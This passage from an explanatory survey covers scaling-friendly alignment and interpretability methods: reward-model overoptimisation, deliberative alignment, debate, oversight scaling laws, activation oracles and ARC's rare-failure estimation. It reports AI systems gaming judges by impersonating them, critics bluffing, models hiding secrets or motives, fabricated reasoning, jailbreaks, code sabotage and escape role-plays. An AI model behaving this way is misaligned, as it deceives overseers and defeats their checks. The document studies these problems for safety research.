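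They still want to look inside models. They compare AI to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule, and recommend "representation engineering", which Hendrycks helped develop. It strengthens or suppresses patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, much as steering vectors do. They say they have used it to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less able to recall dangerous knowledge. To support working at the level of these patterns, they note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

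This approach avoids much of the labour problem, because a researcher can look for honesty in a large model with roughly the same set of examples as in a small one. It doesn't avoid the complexity problem, because a single pattern for honesty is a far cruder summary than a circuit, so by Hendrycks and Hiscott's own reasoning it should miss rare cases too. Missing them matters less if the aim is to change behaviour and tests can show whether it changed, but then the tests have to cover the rare cases.

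Potts disputes that the record is poor. He cites a 2013 method for tracing activity inside an image classifier back to parts of the image. Its inventors used it to find a better classifier. He also cites the discovery of induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in a text. That discovery led to better designs for some newer networks. He compares people who think AI is engineering and can do without theory to epidemiologists who say they don't need genetics.

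Potts also rejects the assumption that interpretability leads to the kind of hand-crafted system that loses to scale. His example is positional encoding, which a transformer uses to keep track of word order. By studying transformers and what they learned, researchers found encodings that scaled better than the original ones and helped make today's very long inputs possible. The new encodings had no knowledge of language built in, so the bitter lesson gives no reason to expect the improvement to be temporary. Potts calls this interpretability only "in a broad sense", and researchers did not have to reverse-engineer a whole model to do it. The example is therefore good evidence that interpretability can be a worthwhile investment even if it explains only a small share of a model, but it does little to defend the more ambitious goal of explaining everything.

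Potts concedes that he still has no success story to point to for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions it gave the model. As far as the public knew, circuit analysis played no part. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging how risky a model was, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

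## Alignment methods meant to improve with compute

People who accept Sutton's lesson and give up on reverse-engineering can still look for safety methods that make good use of computation. In a short forum post from May 2025, *The Sweet Lesson*, Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus, argued that if the bitter lesson is right, solutions to AI safety need to get better with more compute.

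Ren and colleagues had already drawn a different conclusion from Sutton in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024). They advised safety researchers to work on problems that more capable models won't solve anyway. Hoogland's requirement is about the solutions to those problems.

### Ideal limits

More compute only helps if it moves a method towards something safe. Hoogland therefore asks about a method's ideal limit, meaning what it would do with unlimited compute and data. He borrows a division of labour from a talk by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, in which theorists work out whether the limit is safe, making simplifying assumptions if necessary, and experimenters check whether those assumptions hold and whether real training gets close to the limit.

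One of Hoogland's examples is Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a guardrail that estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Bengio and colleagues expect its estimates to converge on the correct answer as compute grows. Theorists would have to prove this convergence, and experimenters would have to show that a real system gets close enough with an affordable amount of compute. Hoogland's list also includes sparse autoencoders and the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) attempt to find explanations algorithmically, but most of his examples are not about interpretability.

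One reader asked what was new, since people already called such methods "scalable". Someone pointed out in reply that "scalable oversight" means extending human-level supervision to systems with superhuman abilities, not improving with compute. Debate and similar methods often do improve with compute, but their designers had hoped for this without saying so. A method might get steadily better with compute and still be useless once the supervisors can't judge the system's work.

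Stephen McAleer makes a more urgent case in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (2025), a talk that Noam Brown presented for him, noting his own disagreements. McAleer worries that developers put huge amounts of compute into reinforcement learning and then add a little alignment training at the end. A capable model might learn to behave well only on tasks that look like alignment training. He wants developers to align models throughout reinforcement learning, using techniques that also scale with compute.

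### Reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard alignment method of recent years, already improves with scale. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model may find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

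Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its gold score, which they treated as the true score.

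The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, and the researchers used its square root, d:

d² = KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The average gold score R, counted from the score of an ordinary answer, then followed this curve:

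R = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The researchers chose this form after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they replaced βd with β log d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this second form also fits methods with no separate reward model.

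Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for a small reward model, and a larger one has half the β. These values are invented, but the formulas are the fitted ones:

| Answers sampled (n) | d | True score, small reward model | True score, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

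With the small reward model, the true score peaks at about 150 answers. At 24 million answers, the chosen ones are no better than ordinary ones, although the reward model's score has kept rising. The larger reward model doubles the peak, but the true score would also fall if sampling continued.

In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the reward models grew. A commenter on Hoogland's post cited this as evidence that RLHF is another method that scales. But any fixed reward model with β above zero fails Hoogland's test of the ideal limit, because enough optimisation against it makes the answers worse than no optimisation at all. Extra compute helps if it goes into the reward model, but using it to optimise against that model past the peak makes the answers worse.

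More human feedback also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the possible gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

If K is much smaller than log M, the developer misses possible improvement, and if it is much larger, the model starts exploiting the reward model's errors. The researchers tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted the results closely, while curves proportional to M or √M did not. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%, and raising it another 40% would take a total of about 60 billion. If people have to make the comparisons, RLHF is limited by the same shortage of human attention as reverse-engineering.

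Both studies also take the gold model's scores as correct. Human raters sometimes choose answers that look good but aren't, and neither curve includes that error.

### Deliberative alignment

Developers can also give a model their rules in writing. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training reasoning models on the text of safety specifications and teaching them to reason about the rules before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the usual steps. A strong reasoning model, the teacher, gets a request with the relevant rules and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers discard the responses that a reward model rates as bad, delete the rules from the remaining requests, and train a student model on these examples so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. They often then train the student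 further with reinforcement learning.

More compute at the time of use lets a model reason for longer, which gives it more chance to notice that a request breaks a rule. In OpenAI's tests, its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests while still answering legitimate ones, The Decoder reported. Those models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. Zaremba and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2025, when they found that models resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the rules) better when they reasoned for longer.

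The benefit depends on what attackers can do. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2026), the benefit fades when attackers can send images or use the model's gradients, which show how to adjust an input to get a desired output. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) reports that when attackers can see the model's intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently makes models easier to attack.

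Using a larger teacher didn't reliably make the student safer either. Pathmanathan and Huang combined seven teachers with six students of up to 14 billion parameters. The larger teachers gave safer answers themselves. Some students reasoned about safety but still gave an unsafe answer.

The same students often gave a safe answer when asked again, so the researchers had them write eight answers and tried different ways of choosing one:

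- Choosing at random made almost no difference.
- Choosing the answer the model was most certain of made attacks more successful.
- Choosing the answer whose activations least resembled those of the model before safety training cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. It also lowered scores in mathematics and general knowledge by about 8% and 11%.

The extra compute therefore helped only with a good rule for choosing. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) similarly reports that letting a reward model pick among several answers made them more helpful but not much safer, probably because the reward model gave more weight to content than to safety.

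Hoogland's question about the limit is whether the model learns the specification itself or shortcuts that produce the same answers in training. The unsafe answers from Pathmanathan and Huang's student models resembled the original model's, which suggests that the students had kept some of its behavior. That is a reason for caution, though small models trained on another model's reasoning may behave differently from a large model that OpenAI trained directly.

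### Debate

A written rule is of little use if the supervisor can't tell whether an answer follows it. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 for cases like this. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person or an AI, decides which is right. The hope is that the judge can recognize a flaw once a debater points it out, even if the judge would never have found it alone. With more compute, developers can use better debaters, run more rounds or do more training.

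In theoretical work, researchers have designed versions of debate in which an honest debater needs only moderate computation to compete with a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. They are also working on the problem of "obfuscated arguments", which are persuasive but too hard for the judge to check.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the solver earned reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. It soon learned tricks such as inserting text that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its answers, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell.

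In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The researchers put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak afterward. This matters because in real use nobody would have the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

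In early debate runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, and they think debaters will normally end up hacking the judge without some such restriction. With a weaker judge, the critic bluffed and made up quotations. Debate training also took more steps to reach its peak.

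Hoogland hoped that longer, deeper debates would make people more confident in the result. So far, extra rounds have helped only sometimes. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit on programming problems and logic puzzles. The models in that study had not been trained to debate, so later rounds might still be useful during training.

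People seem to benefit too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single AI that argued for one side didn't help. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges were not significantly more accurate, so using more compute to add judges helped little.

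Nearly all these experiments use questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to score the judge, but supervisors would need debate most for questions whose answers are unknown. Brown pointed out that McAleer's own proposal, which pits a grader against a model that tries to fool it, has the same weakness. It needs correct answers during training and relies on the grader staying robust on questions without them.

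### When the overseen system is much stronger

If compute makes both the supervisor and the supervised system better, the outcome depends on which of them gains more. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In a game, the chance that a player wins depends on how many rating points the opponent is ahead:

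p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They estimated separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games, since general ability helps more with some tasks than with others.

They also calculated the chance of success for a chain of models, each of which oversees a slightly stronger one. Every link has to hold, so five links that each work 90% of the time would succeed together only 59% of the time. With a general gap of 400 points and the best number of links, they estimated these success rates:

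| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time, and at this gap judges did barely better than guessing. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability on three of the four debate datasets, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In the code game, the saboteur gained more from general ability, mainly because stronger models more often produced sabotage that worked.

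These estimates come from simple games in which researchers told models to misbehave, so they are poor forecasts for any real system. A gap in general ability may also be the wrong thing to measure. Elasky and colleagues found that debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models, and that the judge's general ability did not predict which pairs would benefit. In the three pairs that did, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Brown disagrees with McAleer's view that small monitors are bound to fail, arguing that monitoring a task can be easier than doing it.

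The best format may also depend on the capability gap between the judge and the AI systems. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when two AI systems worked through their disagreement together than when the systems debated, while stronger judges did about 3% worse.

### The "second bitter lesson"

Some people think all this work repeats the mistake Sutton described, because alignment researchers now believe that safety requires clever designs, as AI researchers once believed about progress. On this view, a second bitter lesson would be that what happens depends on natural selection, a force as general as search and learning. The argument is that autonomous AI systems will choose many of their own subgoals, and if there are enough of these systems, the ones best at spreading will become the most common, whatever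 their designers wanted.

The first half of this worry is too broad. Sutton objected to human ideas that stop helping as computation grows, and debate is a fairly simple idea that people can apply to many tasks. The worry applies better to the word limit in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. They had to find it by trial and error, and it also stops critics from explaining subtle mistakes properly. If every new model and judge needs fixes like this, alignment will depend on scarce human ingenuity.

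The argument from natural selection assumes that AI systems compete to copy themselves. At present, developers decide which models to train and run, and can select for safety as well as usefulness. Commercial pressure may weaken that control, and models that could copy themselves without permission would escape it. But neither outcome follows from the bitter lesson.

Another reply, from *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), is that safety will need several layers of defence rather than one brilliant idea. No single technique then has to work perfectly, but the layers need different weaknesses. For example, a reward model and a debate judge that both overrate long answers would let many of the same mistakes through.

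## Training AI systems to do the interpreting

Researchers can also accept the bitter lesson and still look inside models by training AI systems to interpret them. Such systems should improve with more data and computation, and people would only have to read their output.

The work began in 2023, when OpenAI researchers had one language model label the neurons of another based on texts that strongly activated each neuron. They scored each label by having a simulator use it to predict the neuron's activity on new texts, then measuring how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. In 2023 and 2024, other groups built "interpretability agents", language models with tools for running experiments on a network's components. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, point out that these agents are mostly off-the-shelf models not trained for interpretability,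 which limits how good they can get at it.

### Steinhardt's three steps

Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce, who worked on that paper, proposed a different approach in December 2025 under the name "scalable end-to-end interpretability". It has three steps:

1. Choose a task that a system can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internals. It might have to predict the effect of an intervention, or find the neurons that switch a given behaviour off.
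2. Train an assistant on this task with a large amount of data.
3. Make what the assistant has learned readable, either by forcing the information through a narrow channel that people can inspect or by rewarding explanations that help people.

Researchers can measure success at the first step, as Sutton's lesson requires, by comparing the assistant's predictions with what the network does. Steinhardt hopes the assistant will become superhuman at understanding one particular model. He values sparse features because people can inspect them, whether or not they match how the network stores information.

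### Predictive Concept Decoders

Huang and colleagues built an assistant of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. An encoder reads Llama's activations at each token and picks out a few active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights, gets only these concepts and a question about Llama. For an activation list a, the encoder computes

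a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

Like a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps only the largest entries, here the top 16. The rows of W_enc are the dictionary's directions, b is a constant offset, and W_emb turns the 16 entries back into a list of numbers that the decoder can take as input. The encoder learns concepts that help the decoder predict text, whereas an SAE learns concepts that help rebuild the activations.

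For each training example, the researchers cut 48 tokens of web text into three equal parts. Llama read the first two, the encoder compressed Llama's activations at the second, and the decoder predicted the third. This required no labeling. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as marital status. Since the encoder never receives the question, it has to pass on concepts that are useful for answering many different questions.

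The main comparison was with LatentQA, a 2024 method that trains a decoder on the full activations with no bottleneck. On questions about users' gender and age, which the researchers had left out of the question training, the concept decoder matched LatentQA once it had trained on 36 million tokens of web text. They also tested it on behaviour that Llama doesn't report accurately:

- **Jailbreaks.** The researchers disguised 50 harmful requests in three ways and asked what the assistant was thinking about. When the request was part of a story about a dream, the decoder named the harmful action half the time, and every other method did so less than 30% of the time. With the most complicated disguise, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success.
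- **Secret hints.** Llama got a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about a large prime number. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoders usually revealed the hint, and the version without a bottleneck did best.
- **Implanted concepts.** The researchers added a direction for a concept such as oceans to Llama's activations. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself, although it had never trained on altered activations.

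More training data generally helped. With the bottleneck, the decoder began to detect the hardest jailbreak and the secret hints only at around 72 million tokens. But the scores for how well people could understand the concepts levelled off somewhere past 100 million, and the scores of SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. The evidence for scaling comes from an eightfold range of data on one fairly small model.

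### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, left out the bottleneck and relied on varied training data. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained to take activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation list v and then a question in ordinary English. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add v to the oracle's own activations h at the placeholder:

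h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any layer arrive at a suitable strength.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and most asked for the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. The third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on a newer type of GPU for a 70-billion-parameter one. The researchers didn't have to write new questions for the larger model.

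The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another, the model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Training on all three kinds of data gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the researchers also compared two training sets of 400,000 examples each. The more varied set gave better results on most tests, and increasing the number of examples from 400,000 to a million improved results further.

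Oracles were less useful on ordinary reasoning. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked them what a model was uncertain about as it worked through problems in mathematics, logic and physics. About half the answers, such as "the model is uncertain about its calculations", were too vague to be wrong. Others were specific but absurd. For a puzzle about melting ice cubes, one answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

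Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues tried to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026; also published as a forum post that June). Their biggest improvement came from better questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations there. They also trained on text the model had written itself, used activations from five neighbouring layers and made the added activations stronger. Together, the changes raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing earns zero. A combined score for avoiding invented or plainly wrong answers rose from 69% to 85%.

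Even so, they call the gains in capability marginal. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched simple probes but never clearly beat them. They also warn that, although loss on the word-prediction task falls very smoothly with more training, the oracle may only be getting better at the surface statistics of text. A smooth scaling curve is poor evidence of better interpretation if the oracle can improve its score without learning to interpret.

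### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Oracles need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this requirement at Anthropic. Their system has two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser V turns an activation list h into a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor R tries to recover h from those paragraphs alone. Training minimises the average of

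‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report progress as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if R always predicts the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation exactly. They can't train V by making small adjustments to its words, so they use reinforcement learning, in which V writes several descriptions and receives more reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish as the score rose. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude. They also checked whether V and R in the final system were using a private code. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

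The share of variance explained rose from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8 during training, with each doubling of training steps adding about the same amount. Descriptions also became more informative on all the researchers' tests, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

However, reconstruction can improve while the descriptions become less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained such systems on an 8-billion-parameter model for 500 rounds. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at conveying how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that V drops such details when other details improve reconstruction more.

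The method also takes a lot of compute to use. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Whether the answers come from the activations

All these systems face the same objection. A learned interpreter is a capable language model, so it may guess a sensible answer from the text, use its own knowledge or make something up. People who rely on it have to trust a second model that they understand no better than the first.

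In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared a LatentQA decoder that had access to Llama's activations with an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. They used a benchmark from earlier work, with questions such as which currency a country uses. Both got 64% right on average. With another model, the text-only version got 68% and the decoder got 61%. Success on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a decoder is reading activations.

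The researchers next trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, so the decoder had no other source for the answers. The decoder's accuracy fell to zero, though this test may be too hard, since the decoder would have had to produce names it had never seen. The reverse experiment is more worrying. The researchers taught the facts to the decoder but not to the model under study, so a decoder that drew only on that model should have scored zero. It answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute, so it was presenting facts from its own training as if they came from the other model.

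Karvonen and colleagues ran a version that randomly assigned familiar attributes to invented people. Their oracles for openly available models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These oracles seem to get some information from activations, though those for the open models were usually wrong.

Another way to test for guessing is to keep the words the same and change the model's internal state. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, and inserted identical neutral phrases into its reasoning. They then gave an oracle only the activations at those phrases and asked whether the model lacked information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. This counts against the oracle only if the activations at those phrases differed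 between the two versions, which is likely but not certain. Bauer and colleagues included a similar test in their benchmark and report that it was one of the tests on which their new oracle improved significantly.

The best evidence that activations add information beyond the text comes from Bazzani and Mossing. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model to guess facts about a text's author, such as native language, from either the text or descriptions of the model's own activations. It did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question, so its activations evidently contained information that it couldn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still with only the text. Asking a stronger model may therefore work as well as reading a weak model's activations, but a developer can't do this when checking its most capable model.

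Bazzani and Mossing also cite a less encouraging finding by Karvonen and other researchers. Several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is close to the tasks Steinhardt wanted assistants to learn, so the result matters more than a failure on trivia would.

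### Invented details

Descriptions from natural language autoencoders often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied the standard method to three families of open models and found that unsupported details increased during training. Training on distributions of possible activations instead of single ones slowed the increase without making the descriptions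 less useful.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 check descriptions against the text and rewarded accuracy for the last 50 rounds of training, which made the claims substantially more accurate. When they rewarded accuracy from the start, the descriptions became vague and hedged, which also reduces errors.

Users can also filter an oracle's answers by asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues found that single answers were right 47% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94% were right, but only a fifth of the cases remained. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, likewise found that agreement between repeated answers was the best guide to whether an answer was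 right when the oracle writes freely. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless.

All these checks test claims that people can compare with a text or a known secret. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the model is doing internally, such as whether it is trying to mislead a grader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right state, not that the description is true of that state. In the same way, "the man who stole the money" can lead a listener to the right man even if he stole nothing. To find out whether a state does what it is described as doing, researchers have to intervene on it, as they did when they swapped Texas for California in the circuit for state capitals.

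Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some interventions. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activations suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. The line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. This supports the claim about the planned rhyme, but each new claim would need a similar experiment.

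### What a bottleneck guarantees

Huang and colleagues partly address the problem of trust. Their decoder receives only 16 concepts per token, so when its output includes a surprising claim, people can look up which concepts were active. When they asked it about Llama's refusals of harmful requests, its answers cited legal liability about half the time, although Llama's own responses usually discuss the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts.

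That label also included full stops and references to future events, and a concept this broad might be active on many harmless requests. A second case is more convincing. Llama often answers incorrectly when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and the decoder sometimes mentioned dates when asked what else Llama was considering. Date-related concepts were active over 90% of the time. Earlier work had shown that suppressing date-related neurons corrects the mistake.

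All the decoder's information about Llama's state comes through the bottleneck as a short list of concepts, but the decoder can still draw its own conclusions from that list. If the active concepts are about bombs and the law, it can produce an explanation about liability whether or not that was the actual cause of Llama's response. Another model writes the concept labels, although people can check them against example texts. On the hardest jailbreak, the bottleneck kept out most of the information the decoder needed, so developers may be tempted to remove it to get better answers.

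A learned interpreter that isn't fully trustworthy can still be useful if people treat its output as a lead to check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The interpreter's descriptions of the model's activations kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples confirmed the explanation independently of the interpreter's descriptions.

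### AI systems in place of human researchers

Learned interpreters produce far more text than people can read, so AI systems have begun reading it too. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate a model that researchers had trained to hide a bad motive. Claude questioned the model, chose which activations to describe, formed hypotheses and wrote the final report. The descriptions let it find the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible, but they didn't help it find significantly more of the model's individual quirks.

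AI systems have also taken over much of the routine work. Software labelled all 32,768 concepts in the dictionary that Huang and colleagues built. A person spending six minutes on each label would have needed more than a year and a half of full-time work. Claude models wrote the questions for the new activation oracles, extracted claims from descriptions, checked them against the text and scored the results.

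People still decided what counted as a good result. Two of the Anthropic researchers graded 22 of the investigator's reports by hand and adjusted the AI grader's instructions until it agreed with them. For another measurement, they checked 186 descriptions by hand. Bauer and colleagues tried to use an AI judge's ratings as the reward for training oracles, but the judge couldn't reliably tell good answers from bad ones. Some scores rose and others fell, and the researchers weren't confident the new oracle was any more useful. They advise people to read the training data and the oracle's answers themselves.

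Designing a test or calibrating a grader takes about as long for a large model as for a small one, but the work has to be repeated as models get stronger. Bazzani and Mossing's test uses authors' native languages, so it works only on models that can't already identify those languages from the text. Opus 4.8 can, so anyone testing an interpreter on a model that strong must first find something else that the model knows but can't report.

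## Explanations found by algorithm at a cost tied to training

Steinhardt's assistants and the other learned interpreters still produce text for people to read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory group that Paul Christiano runs, wants explanations that people don't need to read. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman describes explanations in a formal language that could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate how the network behaves. Neyman calls this full, algorithmic understanding, and contrasts it with the partial, human understanding that nearly all other interpretability research aims at.

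ARC largely agrees with Hendrycks and Hiscott that networks are too complex for people to understand, but concludes that a person shouldn't have to be able to grasp the whole explanation.

### Probabilities too small to sample

ARC mainly wants to estimate how likely a model is to do something catastrophic. Neyman imagines a model M and a catastrophe detector C, perhaps a group of AI systems that investigate each output at length. C returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Developers search for a distribution D of inputs that makes catastrophes likely, and train M to make them unlikely. Both steps require the probability of catastrophe, which is the average value of C(M(x)) over inputs x drawn from D.

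If the model fails catastrophically once in a trillion inputs, the obvious method of running many inputs and counting the catastrophes will probably find none in a billion runs. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies. This failure could be almost impossible to trigger in testing and then happen constantly from 2032 onwards.

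Neyman shows how structure could help. Suppose C returns 1 only when three conditions all hold. Each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Waiting for a catastrophe to occur would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in total. But the result depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Counting how often each condition holds can't show whether they are independent, so that has to come from the explanation.

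### Deduction instead of sampling

A sampling-based estimate of the average comes from running the network on some inputs and assuming that the others would give similar results. A deductive estimate, which ARC usually calls a mechanistic estimate, is worked out from the network's structure.

Sampling-based and mechanistic estimators can give very different answers. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. Someone tests a hundred inputs, and the network returns 1 every time. A sampling-based estimator would put the average at 1. By ARC's standard, a mechanistic estimator should put it at 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, because there is no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave like the hundred tested. If the network always returns 1, ARC expects a short explanation of this to exist,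 and the estimator can return 1 only once it has that explanation.

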